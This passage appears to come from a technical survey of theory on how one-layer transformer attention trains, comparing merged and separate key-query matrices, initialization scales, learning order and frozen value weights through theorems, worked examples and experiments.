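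"Necessary" is also too strong as a general claim. Han and Ghoshdastidar found an exception in a four-head network that had to detect two symbols at once. Training attention alone worked about as well as their output-first schedule, and ordinary joint training beat both. They suspect that, with several heads, some have random output weights that already favour a target symbol, so those heads get a useful signal from the start. They expect the order to matter most in narrow, shallow models, so it would matter least in the models people use in practice.

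The choice of optimizer may also weaken the order. Sign descent moves a weight as far for a tiny gradient as for a large one, so attention lags only while its gradients are zero or inconsistent in sign. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) provides a counterexample to the order among heads. It analyses an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each matrix update across directions, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

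On the early-order view, the output weights should still start learning before attention does when an assumption is dropped, even if the theorem no longer describes the final weights correctly. The view would be hard to defend if, from ordinary random starts, attention regularly found the right tokens before the output weights carried any information about the label. It would also be much less interesting if the order held but later training routinely undid what the first steps had selected.

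### Where the views fit together and where they part

The three views conflict only when they concern the same assumption and the same outcome. Zhang and colleagues' results for attention without the softmax show that merging K and Q can be a convenient way to predict the final solution but can seriously distort the predicted path. Han and Ghoshdastidar accept that separate key, query and value matrices would change the dynamics and bias of gradient descent, which is consistent with their claim that the output leads.

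Researchers who criticize one simplification also rely on others. Zhang and colleagues drop the softmax, and Li and colleagues use two-token inputs, a fixed final layer and noise perpendicular to the signal. Both groups defend these choices with experiments in less restricted settings, as someone who holds the convenience view would.

Chen and colleagues support their schedule with two arguments that imply different results when the blocks are trained in another order. If the schedule is only a convenience, a proof could use another order and reach the same mechanism, whereas if the rates reflect a real order, reversing it should do harm. Reversing the order does harm in Han and Ghoshdastidar's single-head task, which favours the early-order view for networks of that kind.

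The table lists what each view implies for the eight questions on which they disagree. The entries extend the arguments above, and in several rows, especially the one on depth, nobody who holds these views has stated the predictions in this form.

| Question | Convenience view | Dependence view | Early-order view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterization: K and Q separate | Attention selects the same tokens | Intermediate solutions differ, and so may the final one when data are scarce | The output still leads, and small K and Q delay attention further |
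| Initialization: larger or random | The same mechanism forms at a different speed | Attention may saturate on other tokens, or the weights may barely move | The lag shrinks if some heads start with informative outputs |
| Order of learning: all weights at once | The stages blur but lead to the same result | What the output learns early can change the target of attention | The output leads without a schedule, and attention-first training fails in narrow models |
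| Embeddings: overlapping | Interference adds a small error | Interference changes the selected tokens or blocks learning | The first gradients still favour the informative token if the dimension and sample are large enough |
| Data: finite and noisy | The error shrinks as the sample grows | Attention may concentrate on noise | Learning succeeds once the signal in the first gradients exceeds the sampling noise |
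| Saturation: training stops early | The weights are already close to the limiting rule | The network may stop at a different solution | The first steps have largely settled the selection, so the limit matters less |
| Optimizer: Adam | Adam finds the same tokens faster | Adam finds different tokens or generalizes differently | The order survives, perhaps with a much shorter lag |
| Depth: many layers | Each layer learns roughly as it would alone | Layers change each other's inputs and form mechanisms that no one-layer proof covers | Attention in lower layers waits until the layers above it carry information |

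## One merged key-query matrix or two separate ones

Transformers train K and Q separately, whereas most of the proofs above assume that the merged matrix W = KQᵀ is trained directly. Both forms can express the same functions if K and Q have enough columns, since the rank of KQᵀ can't exceed the number of columns (the head dimension). But they train differently, because when K and Q are separate, how far a gradient step moves their product depends on how large they already are.

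### What the chain rule does to the update

Write G for the gradient of the loss in W. Merged gradient flow is simply dW/dt = −G. For separate matrices, the chain rule gives

dK/dt = −GQ and dQ/dt = −GᵀK,

and the product rule then gives

dW/dt = −(G QQᵀ + KKᵀG).

With separate key and query matrices, the gradient is multiplied by QQᵀ on one side and KKᵀ on the other, so their product W grows faster in directions where K and Q are already large.

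The size of the speedup follows from a conservation law. KᵀK and QᵀQ both change at the rate −(KᵀGQ + QᵀGᵀK), so the difference KᵀK − QᵀQ stays constant under gradient flow, though only approximately with finite steps. If the difference starts at zero (a balanced start), it stays zero, so KKᵀ = (WWᵀ)^½ and QQᵀ = (WᵀW)^½. The update then depends only on G and W. A lemma in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* uses this to rewrite separate training as merged training with a gradient rescaled by the current W.

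Any matrix W is a sum of terms σabᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors and the singular value σ is the size of the term. Each term raises the logits of tokens that point along a when the query points along b. As σ rises, the loss falls at the rate −aᵀGb, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. In merged training, σ grows at this same rate, while in separate training from a balanced start it grows at 2σ times this rate.

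In the scalar case, w = kq. Suppose the negative loss gradient with respect to w is always 1. If k and q are trained separately from k = q = 0.01, then dk/dt = q and dq/dt = k, so both factors grow as 0.01·exp(t) and w reaches 1 at time 4.6. Merged training from the same w = 0.0001 reaches 1 at about time 1. Now add a second, independent direction with the same starting values and a negative gradient of 0.5. When the first direction's weight reaches 1, the second's is 0.5 in merged training and 0.01 in separate training, so training k and q separately turns a twofold difference in gradient into a hundredfold difference in weight.

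*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* concludes from the lemma that merged training with a rising learning rate closely approximates separate training. This is true for a single direction but not for two. A shared learning rate would keep the two directions at a ratio of about 2 to 1 however the rate changed over time, whereas separate training in effect gives each direction its own learning rate.

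The balanced start also matters. In the scalar case, w generally grows at a rate equal to the pull times √(c² + 4w²), where c = k² − q² is the conserved difference. While w is small compared with c, the square root is nearly constant and separate training looks like merged training. A large imbalance therefore delays the difference between the two until w outgrows c. For example, if both directions start from k = 1 and q = 0, w reaches 1 in the first direction at time 0.72, when it is 0.39 in the second. If K and Q both start at zero, both gradients are zero and training never begins. A merged matrix can train from zero, and several of the proofs compared earlier start it there.

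In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, scalar equations like these describe a whole linear attention model. K and Q start at the same small multiple of the identity, and their eigenvectors then stay fixed throughout training. Each eigenvector direction follows its own scalar equation, which is the same for K and Q.

### Nuclear norm and Frobenius norm

With v frozen, the max-margin theorems show that merged training favours the separating matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm. For separate K and Q, the norm-bounded minimizers of Tarzanagh and colleagues instead favour a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The scalar case shows why. Among all pairs with kq = w, the smallest k² + q² is 2|w|, so keeping k² + q² small keeps |w| small.

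Suppose W is diagonal with entries w₁ and w₂, the query is (1, 1), and the optimal token minus the other token is (1, 0.5). The optimal token's score leads by at least 1 when w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is (0.8, 0.4) in the Frobenius norm and (1, 0) in the nuclear norm. The gradients for w₁ and w₂ share the same softmax factor, so their ratio is always 2 to 1, and merged training from zero keeps w₂ at half of w₁. In separate training, each entry is the product of a key weight and a query weight. If these weights all start at 0.01, w₂ equals 0.01·√w₁, which is 1% of w₁ when w₁ = 1 and 0.1% when w₁ = 100.

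Both solutions select the optimal token in this input, but they can select different tokens in a new one. If the difference between the two tokens is (−0.1, 1) and the query is the same, the merged solution scores the first token higher by 0.32, while the separate solution scores the second higher by 0.1. A proof with a merged matrix could therefore be right about which tokens a network selects in its training data but wrong about which it would select in other inputs.

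*Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow on K and Q. In its main theorem, K and Q are diagonal, and each diagonal entry of W starts at zero with one of its two factors non-zero. Each entry is then a constant times the hyperbolic sine of twice its accumulated pull. Because the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, if an entry's accumulated pull stays a fixed proportion below the largest, its share of the weight shrinks toward zero. When the merged matrix is trained from zero, each entry equals its accumulated pull, so such an entry keeps its share.

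The theorem needs many assumptions besides the diagonal matrices:

- The prediction vector v is frozen, the loss is exponential, and the optimal tokens are unique and separable.
- All non-optimal tokens in an input have the same score. (Sheen and colleagues note that small differences would require only a slight change to the proof.)
- The head dimension is at least the embedding dimension.
- The direction of W, rescaled so that the smallest lead is 1, has a limit. The theorem identifies this limit but doesn't prove that it exists.
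- The starting loss is no higher than it would be if attention were entirely on non-optimal tokens in any one input and entirely on the optimal token in all the others.

The last condition prevents any input from saturating on a wrong token, because gradient flow never raises the loss. It is easy to meet with two inputs but harder with many. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs of ten tokens each, all with the same difference between the optimal score and the rest, and attention starts uniform. That difference must then be at least about 69. The required difference grows roughly as the number of tokens per input times the logarithm of the number of inputs.

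A second theorem allows K and Q that aren't diagonal, but it restricts the data severely. The optimal tokens of different inputs must be perpendicular, and each query must be parallel to its own optimal token. The non-optimal tokens of each input must come in pairs that cancel except along the optimal token. The singular vectors of K and Q must line up with the optimal tokens and queries at initialization, and gradient flow then preserves this alignment.

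Under these conditions, however, the theorem's limit has the smallest Frobenius norm as well as the smallest nuclear norm. Averaging the inequalities for a pair of non-optimal tokens gives a lower bound on one singular value of W, and each input has its own singular value. Setting every singular value to its lower bound minimizes both their sum (the nuclear norm) and the sum of their squares (the squared Frobenius norm). The second theorem therefore shows that separate matrices can reach the optimal tokens without being diagonal, but it doesn't show how separate and merged training differ. The evidence for a difference comes from the diagonal theorem.

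For general matrices, different matrices can minimize the two norms when inputs overlap. Suppose there are two inputs of two tokens each, with queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the optimal token minus the other token is (1, 0) in the first input and about (0.71, 0.71) in the second. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm has these two differences as its columns, so it has rank two. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one because both of its columns point in the same direction, halfway between the two differences. Its nuclear norm is 1.53, compared with 1.85 for the first matrix, but its Frobenius norm is higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.41. The result of Tarzanagh and colleagues on norm-bounded minimizers suggests that training separate key and query matrices would tend toward the shared direction, but neither theorem of Sheen and colleagues covers this case.

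Sheen and colleagues point out that a preference for low rank fits earlier findings that the weights of pretrained transformers tend to have low rank. This is weak support, because low rank in a network trained with weight decay could come from the weight decay, from gradient descent or from both. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the entries of K and Q, which by the arithmetic above acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of KQᵀ and so also favors low rank.

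### One drop in the loss or several

Zhang and colleagues compared the two forms in a setting where the weights stay finite. They removed the softmax and trained the resulting linear attention on in-context regression. Each prompt contains N inputs xₙ with answers yₙ = w·xₙ, where w is a new random vector for each prompt, and the model must predict the answer for a query input x_q. The inputs have dimension D and covariance matrix Λ. Let β be the average of yₙxₙ over the prompt. One head then predicts

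v·βᵀUx_q,

where v is a single trainable value weight and U is the merged key-query matrix. In the separate form with head dimension one, U = kqᵀ for two vectors k and q. The predictions of all heads are added up.

With a merged matrix, gradient flow has only two kinds of fixed point (settings at which the gradient vanishes). One is unstable, with every weight at zero, and the other is the global minimum. When training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau while the weights slowly move away from zero, then drops once. The plateau's length grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale. For inputs with identity covariance, Zhang and colleagues solved exactly for the weights' whole path, which is an S-shaped curve.

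With separate keys and queries, the fixed points of training implement 2^D different functions of the prompt, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. These eigenvectors are the principal components of the inputs, ordered from largest variance to smallest. Starting from small weights, training moves from one fixed point to the next and learns one component at a time. At each step, the key vector of one head turns toward a new eigenvector and the loss drops sharply. If training stops on the plateau after the m-th drop, the model approximately performs regression on only the first m components.

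Zhang and colleagues tested this with D = 4, prompts of 31 examples, four heads and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss fell in four abrupt drops in each of six runs from different random starts, with plateaus at the predicted heights. Their fixed-point conditions give a squared error of 1.00 at the start, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 at the successive plateaus, and 0.14 at the end.

The steps are this sharp because each component of the separate model is a product of three trained factors, v, k and q. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, write the early growth of a head that is learning a component of variance λ as

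τ dv/dt = λ²v²,

where τ sets the unit of time and k and q have the same length as v. From equal small starts, by the time one head has learned the component with variance 0.4, a head heading for the component with variance 0.3 has grown only about 2.3-fold. The merged model also contains a product, v times U, which is why it too has a plateau. But its v multiplies all entries of U equally, so no direction gains an advantage from its own size. In the experiment's data, the four directions of U would start to grow in the ratio 16:9:4:1, which is the ratio of the squared variances.

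Some models can therefore still learn stepwise when K and Q are merged. The one-layer model in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* has a full value matrix, and its loss in the limit of infinite data depends on the product of that matrix and the merged key-query matrix. When the inputs have identity covariance, plain gradient flow on these two matrices has the same form as the equations for K and Q above, so directions that are already large again grow faster.

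The steps also depend on the optimizer. Gangavarapu and colleagues analyse sharpness-aware minimization, which takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and find that models trained with it learn the components at more even speeds. They also raised the accuracy of several language models by up to a relative 18% by training them on more of the examples that are usually learned late. This suggests that real models learn some things much later than others, but it doesn't show that separate key and query matrices are the reason.

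For now, only experiments can indicate how much of this carries over to attention with a softmax. Zhang and colleagues trained softmax versions of both models and again saw one drop in loss with merged weights and several with separate ones. This is good evidence that removing the softmax didn't create the contrast. But their proofs don't cover the softmax, and their regression task doesn't require attention to settle on one token.

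### When both forms reach the same solution

Trained to convergence, the merged and separate models of Zhang and colleagues compute the same function,

βᵀ(Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹x_q,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. For long prompts this is close to least-squares regression. Sheen and colleagues found that the two forms approach different directions. The results are compatible, because in the regression task only one function minimizes the population loss. Two training methods that both reach the minimum must therefore agree. In the separable classification task, infinitely many directions of W bring the loss toward the same lower limit, so the minimum doesn't settle which one training finds.

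Which case applies can depend on the number of training examples. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, separate weights had the advantage only when data were scarce, meaning fewer than one training example per entry of a D × D matrix. Many matrices can fit that little data, so it makes sense that the two forms would end up with different ones. It is less clear why separate weights should generalize better here, because their preference for low nuclear norm helps most when the best matrix has low rank, and the best matrix for this task is diagonal with full rank.

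When the output weights are trained too, equal loss still doesn't guarantee equal attention. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* compares four softmax models, one for each combination of merged or separate key and query matrices with merged or separate output and value matrices. The models predict the next token in sequences from four classes. Each class has ten informative tokens of its own, and all classes share ten uninformative ones. All four models were trained with stochastic gradient descent at equal learning rates until the loss was at most 0.001.

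All four models predicted correctly with high confidence. The two with a merged output-value matrix mostly put their attention on the informative tokens. The model with all matrices separate, as in a standard transformer, made many of its correct predictions with little attention on those tokens. This fits the growth law above, because splitting a matrix in two speeds up its growth once it is large. Separate output and value matrices learn quickly, so the loss is nearly zero before attention has moved far. Raising the learning rate of the keys and queries shifted attention to the informative tokens in every model.

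The effect of merging K and Q on training depends on what else is merged or frozen. If v is frozen and each input has one top-scoring token, a low loss requires attention to select that token whether or not K and Q are merged. Merging then affects the direction of W, how long selection takes and the behaviour on new inputs. If the output is trained, merging can also change how much attention informative tokens receive at a given loss. The case for treating the merge as a mathematical convenience is strongest when only one function minimizes the population loss and training runs to the end. It is weak when training stops early or data is scarce, and for claims about which tokens attention will favour on unfamiliar inputs.

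### Heads of low rank

In practice, the head dimension times the number of heads usually equals the embedding dimension. A layer of width 768 with twelve heads therefore has a head dimension of 64, so each head's matrix KQᵀ has rank at most 64, while a full merged matrix can have rank up to 768.

A low rank can make a selection impossible. With a head dimension of one, every key and query is a single number. A positive query gives the largest logit to the token with the largest key, and a negative query gives it to the token with the smallest, so no query can select the middle one of three tokens. With a head dimension of two, the keys of any number of tokens can be evenly spaced around a circle, and a query can select any token by pointing in the direction of its key. But for a query of fixed length, the gap between the largest logit and the next largest shrinks as the number of tokens grows.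 With 100 tokens and keys of length 1, a query must have a length of about 507 to make this gap 1. A low-rank head may therefore be able to select the same tokens as a merged matrix but need much larger weights.

The theorems of Sheen and colleagues leave the low-rank case open. They require the head dimension to be at least the embedding dimension, because a smaller one limits the rank and makes the minimization problem non-convex. In the example with two overlapping inputs, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one, so a head of dimension one could still represent it, though gradient flow may not find it.

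In linear attention, head rank changes the timing of the steps. Zhang and colleagues show that heads of rank R differ from a larger number of rank-one heads only in that R components share each value weight, and that a higher rank shortens some of the plateaus. Judging from the growth equations, this is probably because three small factors must grow together for a new head to learn a component, whereas a head that has already learned one component can use its large value weight to learn a second. Suppose all weights start at 0.01 along the right directions, prompts are long and τ = 1. After the model has learned the component with variance 0.4, learning the component with variance 0.3 takes about 480 more units of time in a new head, but only a few dozen in the first head.

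Most newer theory still uses the simplest case, in which keys and queries have rank one. Gangavarapu and colleagues assume this throughout, relying on the observation by Zhang and colleagues that the rank-one case captures most of the behaviour at higher ranks.

Measurements on trained models show a more complicated pattern than a steady move toward low rank. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) tracks the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. In the training runs it covers, the ratio rose for queries and fell for keys. As the ratio fell for keys, the spectrum of the key-query product narrowed and attention became more peaked. Experiments with five random seeds support a causal link, since forcing the spectrum of the keys to shrink during training sharpened attention, while holding it at its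 initial spread softened attention.

The balanced equations don't predict this split between queries and keys, because they keep the singular values of K and Q equal. The split could come from an unbalanced initialization, from the optimizer, or from the way token vectors align with the two matrices. In checkpoints of pretrained models, the steady trend appeared in some model families but not in others. Over one full pretraining run, it held early and later faded.

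## Small, zero and large initialization

When K and Q are separate, smaller starting weights keep attention nearly uniform for longer, as in the scalar example above. Starting near zero also helps in proofs, because one can expand the loss in powers of the starting scale to find which weights move first.

### The loss near zero

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* analyzes a one-layer transformer. Its softmax attention is followed by a value matrix V and then a feed-forward block with a matrix A, a tanh activation and an output vector b. All weights start as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation ε. The task is binary classification with the exponential loss exp(−yf).

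Each attention logit contains products of entries of K and Q, so it is of order ε², and attention differs from uniform by about that much. Tanh is nearly linear at this scale, so to leading order the output is the average token multiplied by V, A and b, and its size is of order ε³. K and Q enter the loss only at order ε⁵. The gradients of V, A and b are therefore of order ε², and those of K and Q are of order ε⁴. With ε = 0.01, the gradients of K and Q are about 10,000 times smaller.

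In the leading-order equations, V, A and b change so as to increase E = sᵀVAb. The vector s is the sum of all tokens in the training inputs, with each token multiplied by its input's label and the sum then rescaled to length 1. For "good the" with label +1 and "bad the" with label −1, the two copies of "the" cancel and s points along "good" minus "bad". In the first stage, the model therefore learns how the average inputs of the two classes differ. If they don't differ, there is no leading term, and the expansion gives no direction to learn. For example, the sum is zero when "A A" and "B B" have label +1 while "A B" and "B A" have label −1.

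The gap between the two groups of weights persists while V, A and b grow. Suppose V, A and b all have the same size x, and all constants equal 1. Then x grows at rate x², while K and Q grow at x³ times their own size. By the time x reaches 1, K and Q have grown by a factor of only about 1.6.

Escaping the origin takes time proportional to 1/ε in this model, because three small factors must grow together. In *Focus and Dilution*, the weights outside attention grow exponentially from the start and escape in time of order log(1/ε).

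### Starting at exactly zero

If attention heads start with identical weights, including their output weights, gradient descent gives them identical gradients and they stay identical. This is true whether the weights start at zero or at any other value. A layer with twelve such heads can therefore learn only what twelve copies of one head can express.

Zero initialization can also stop training altogether, as it did above when K and Q both started at zero. The same happens whenever the loss depends on some weights only through a product of factors that are all zero, so the model in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* would not train if V, A and b also started at zero.

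*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* avoids the problem by training a merged key-query matrix, a single value matrix and a single feed-forward matrix between fixed embeddings and a fixed output map. The value and feed-forward matrices have non-zero gradients at zero initialization. The key-query matrix gets no gradient until the value matrix is non-zero, and its early update is then only of order 1/N² for a vocabulary of about N tokens. In this model, attention starts learning late partly because of which weights are merged or frozen.

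Small random weights make the heads slightly different from one another, and training can then magnify those differences. This is how the heads of the linear attention model above came to learn one after another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) presents a general theory that covers this behaviour. In this theory, training moves between saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, and the early solutions need few heads.

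### Condensation and rank collapse

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* divides training into two stages, but it proves much more about the first than about the second.

Its first theorem shows that, under the leading-order equations for V, A and b, E becomes infinite in finite time for almost every Gaussian initialization. This doesn't happen in the real network, because the equations stop being accurate once the weights are no longer small. The theorem does rule out V, A and b staying near zero forever.

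In the second theorem, V condenses, meaning that its non-zero columns line up with s or −s, so that V approaches rank one. The theorem requires an extra condition on the signs and inner products of V, A and b to hold at some moment during training. The proof shows that the condition persists once it holds, but not that training from a random start reaches it. In a synthetic experiment, the proportion of weights and pairs of weights that met the condition approached 100% within the first 200 steps.

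The result on K and Q rests on the separation of gradient sizes described at the start, which is an assumption: after the first stage, V, A and b must be nearly stationary while the entries of K and Q are still of some small order δ. The analysis also drops the tanh. With V, A and b held fixed, K and Q then follow the linear equations

dQ/dt = FK and dK/dt = FᵀQ,

where F depends on the data and the fixed weights. Along a direction of F with singular value σ, K and Q grow like exp(σt). The direction with the largest singular value eventually dominates, so K and Q, each divided by its norm, approach rank one. (If k directions tie for the largest value, the limit has rank at most k.) Given the linear equations, this is a theorem. That training reaches a state where the equations apply is an assumption.

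Even then, the collapse may be incomplete when the equations stop applying, since they hold only while K and Q are small. The leading direction grows from δ to 1 in time log(1/δ)/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. If the second-largest singular value is 80% of σ₁ and both directions start at the same size, then for δ = 0.01 the first is only 2.5 times as large as the second by the end of that time. A near-complete collapse requires a much smaller δ, a wider gap between the singular values, or further collapse later in training.

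The assumption also seems to fit poorly when the network can solve the task with uniform attention. In such a task, the loss keeps falling as V, A and b grow, and F shrinks with it because each example's contribution to F is proportional to its remaining loss. The separation is more plausible when uniform attention leaves an error that only K and Q can remove.

The experiments showed the predicted order. In the synthetic task, a sequence of ten numbers contains one marker, and the model must output the number after the marker, shifted by an amount that depends on the marker. The loss first fell while V and the feed-forward weights condensed, then plateaued while the effective rank of K and Q dropped steeply. A two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text went through the same stages. But the synthetic run started at about a tenth of the standard scale and the Wikipedia run at about an eighteenth,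 and the Wikipedia model had no layer normalization, which rescales token vectors inside most transformers. These runs support the two-stage account for small initialization but don't show how far it extends.

A rank-one key-query matrix severely restricts token selection. As with a head dimension of one, attention can favour only the tokens at one end or the other of a single direction. A rule that selects different tokens for many different queries can form only after the collapse, in a third stage of training that appears in the experiments but that the theorems don't cover.

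Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, had earlier proved a step-by-step version without assuming that the value weights settle first. They trained only the attention weights and made K, Q, the value matrix and the output matrix diagonal. If all weights start at scale α, learning proceeds in stages that each take time of order log(1/α), and each stage adds at most one non-negligible entry to KQᵀ or to the product of the value and output matrices. Their proof requires each stage to end at a strict local minimum, with no ties over which entry grows next. It therefore doesn't apply to the setting of the max-margin theorems, where the weights grow forever and no such minimum exists.

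### The lazy regime

A wide network with larger random weights can fit its data while each weight barely changes. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves a guarantee for this regime that keeps the softmax and holds for finite training sets.

Their network has m attention heads. Head i has a merged key-query matrix Wᵢ and passes its attention-weighted average of tokens through a single neuron with input weights Uᵢ. The network multiplies the neuron's output by a trainable number cᵢ, adds up all heads and divides by √m. The guarantee has several conditions:

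- Token and query vectors have length at most 1, and the query isn't trained.
- The activation and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- Heads start in pairs with the same random Wᵢ and Uᵢ and opposite cᵢ, so the network's initial output is exactly zero. The entries of Wᵢ have variance 1.
- The labels come from a function that the linearized network can represent in the limit of infinitely many heads, with a bound on how far the weights must shift.
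- After every step, the algorithm projects each Wᵢ back to within ρ/√m of its starting value, and does the same for Uᵢ and cᵢ. The radius ρ must be at least as large as the bound on the shift.

For n training examples and τ steps of size 1/√τ, the mean squared training error at the average of the weights over training is, up to constants, at most

D²/√τ + √(D·log(n/p)/m) + √(D³/m), where D = d + log(m/p′).

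The embedding dimension is d, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − p − p′ over the random initialization. The first term falls with more training. The second is the error from approximating the target function with finitely many heads, and the third is the error from treating the network as linear in its weights. The number of heads needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, and the bound does not explicitly depend on sequence length.

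This guarantee is more general than those of most selection theorems because it doesn't require orthogonal or separable tokens, but it covers only the training error. The projection limits how much any head's attention can change. For vectors of length at most 1, the logit gap between two tokens moves by at most 2ρ/√m, where m is the number of heads. The paper's width experiments used ρ = 3 and at most 256 heads. With 256 heads, the limit is 0.375, so a token that starts with 10% of a head's attention can end with at most about 14%. With 10,000 heads, it could reach only 10.6%.

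The loss can still fall because m small changes, each of order 1/√m, add up to a change of order 1 in the output even after division by √m. Training also adjusts U and c, which can fit the labels using the random attention patterns from initialization. So a falling loss in this regime is not evidence that any head has learned to select a token. The earlier argument that a low loss requires selection assumed frozen value weights and a unique best token in each input, and neither assumption holds here.

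Arda and colleagues tested the bound with labels built to satisfy its conditions. As m rose from 8 to 256, the lowest training loss and both approximation errors fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√m. This is good evidence for how the error scales in the lazy regime, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training stays in that regime.

### Evidence at standard scales

Common initialization schemes draw weights with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) calls an initialization small if the standard deviation falls faster than that as d grows. For token vectors with entries of about size 1, independent K and Q at the standard scale produce logits with a standard deviation of about 1. A token whose logit is one standard deviation above the mean then gets about 7.4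 times as much attention as a token whose logit is one below. With both matrices at a tenth of the standard scale, the ratio is 1.02. The expansions assume near-uniform attention, which is accurate at the smaller scale but wrong at the standard one.

Some predictions still hold in a weaker form at standard initialization scales. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision transformers and GPT-2 with Adam from default initializations. They trained all layers and didn't require the weights to be diagonal. The change in the key-query product over training had low rank compared with the initial weights, and its rank grew gradually. The trained product itself needn't have low rank, since it still includes the random initial weights. When they varied the initialization scale of a vision transformer, the pattern weakened as the scale increased.

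Growth laws can also depend on initialization scale in the opposite direction. In the model of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a learned attention coefficient grows faster and at a nearly constant rate from a large initialization, but the simple growth laws break down when the initialization is small.

Initialization size can also affect which solution a model learns. Earlier research on other kinds of neural networks had linked small initialization to simpler solutions. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) tested transformers on a task that combines simple functions. Models with small initialization learned the four component functions, while models with very large initialization memorized individual examples.

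Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, tested this idea in language models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Smaller initialization combined with stronger weight decay raised average benchmark scores by 4.6 points at 0.9 billion parameters and 3.4 points at 2.4 billion. In smaller models, such settings also produced key and query matrices with fewer effective directions, as the condensation theory would suggest. But the main comparison changed initialization and weight decay together, so we can't tell from it how much initialization contributed. The larger model's initialization was also only mildly small. It would be about 54% of the standard scale for a matrix with 2,048 inputs, and it worked slightly better than the much smaller initialization used for the 0.9-billion model. Hang and colleagues also report that small initialization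 can slow training and that loss spikes become more common as such models grow.

A later experiment on small models found that initialization near the standard scale was more reliable than smaller initialization. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained two-layer transformers to apply two permutations in a row and tested them on pairs of permutations that they hadn't seen together. At 1.1 times the standard scale, all 12 runs reached at least 84% accuracy on the new pairs. At half the standard scale, only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%. Without weight decay, accuracy was near chance at every scale, so small initialization alone did not produce the general solution. Weight decay in the middle of training was enough to produce it, but weight decay only in the first quarter left accuracy at chance.

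Ali explains the lower reliability with a linearized model in which the general solution's growth rate is proportional to the square of the starting scale, while memorization's growth rate doesn't depend on the scale. Halving the scale would then make the general solution grow four times more slowly, so memorization would stay ahead for longer. The training runs had a fixed length, so some of the failed runs with a small starting scale might have succeeded with more time. A theorem that lets the starting scale tend to zero and training time tend to infinity would not account for failures caused by too little training time.

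## Frozen value weights and the order in which attention and output are learned

With small initial weights, the value and output weights change first and attention follows. The max-margin theorems go further and freeze v throughout training, so the token scores stay constant and attention has a fixed target.

The earlier pair of sentences, "good the" with label +1 and "bad the" with label −1, shows what changes when v is also trained. With the entries of v in the order "good", "bad", "the", setting v = (1, −1, 0) makes "bad" the highest-scoring token in the second sentence, with a score of 1 against 0 for "the". Setting v = (1, 0, −1) gives "the" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0. Once attention has selected the top-scoring tokens, both versions of v classify the two sentences correctly and by the same margin, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

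Freezing v fixes the outcome before training starts. If v is trained, the outcome depends on the initialization. When training starts from zero, the two copies of "the" cancel and attention in the second sentence moves to "bad". The result is different if v starts at (1, 0, −1) and attention starts nearly saturated, with the logit of "good" far above that of "the", which is equally far above that of "bad". Attention on "the" in the second sentence then makes v's entry for "the" more negative, which raises the score of "the" there and keeps attention on it. A theorem about joint training has to establish which of these outcomes occurs.

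### A task that neither layer can learn alone

Han and Ghoshdastidar study a task in which the network must decide whether a word contains a target symbol s, which is one of the d symbols in an alphabet and is unknown at the start. Words have no maximum length. After each symbol, the word ends with probability 1/(d − 1), which makes exactly half of all words contain s. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the average word is 49 symbols long.

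The network has one attention head. A classification token gives every copy of symbol i the same attention logit αᵢ, and the output attaches a number βᵢ to the symbol. If γᵢ is the total attention on all copies of i in a word, the prediction is

f = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d − 1.

The ideal network has β = 2 for the target symbol s and β = 0 for all other symbols, and it puts all its attention on s whenever s occurs. It then outputs 1 for words that contain s and −1 for the rest.

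For the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient in an attention logit is

∂ℓ/∂αᵢ = (f − y)·γᵢ·(βᵢ − β̄), where β̄ = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d.

As with the slopes shown earlier, attention doesn't move if all the β's are equal, and random β's can move it the wrong way. The label y depends on s, but this doesn't ensure that attention moves the right way. The target's logit gets a gradient only from words that contain the target, and y = 1 in all of those. If we hold α and β fixed and add up this gradient over all d symbols that could have been the target, the total is zero, because the factor f − 1 is common to every term and the terms γᵢ(βᵢ − β̄) sum to zero in every word. A first attention step that raises the target's logit for some choices of target must therefore lower it for others.

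The output does not have this problem. With all weights at zero, f is −1, so only words that contain s produce an error. The target makes up 2/d of such a word on average, and each other symbol slightly less than 1/d. One output step therefore raises the target's β about twice as much as any other symbol's. After that step, the gradient in the target's logit is the average of (f − y)γₛ(1 − γₛ) times the gap between the target's β and the others'. The gradient is negative as long as f stays below 1 on words that contain s, so gradient descent raises the logit.

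### What the impossibility results rule out

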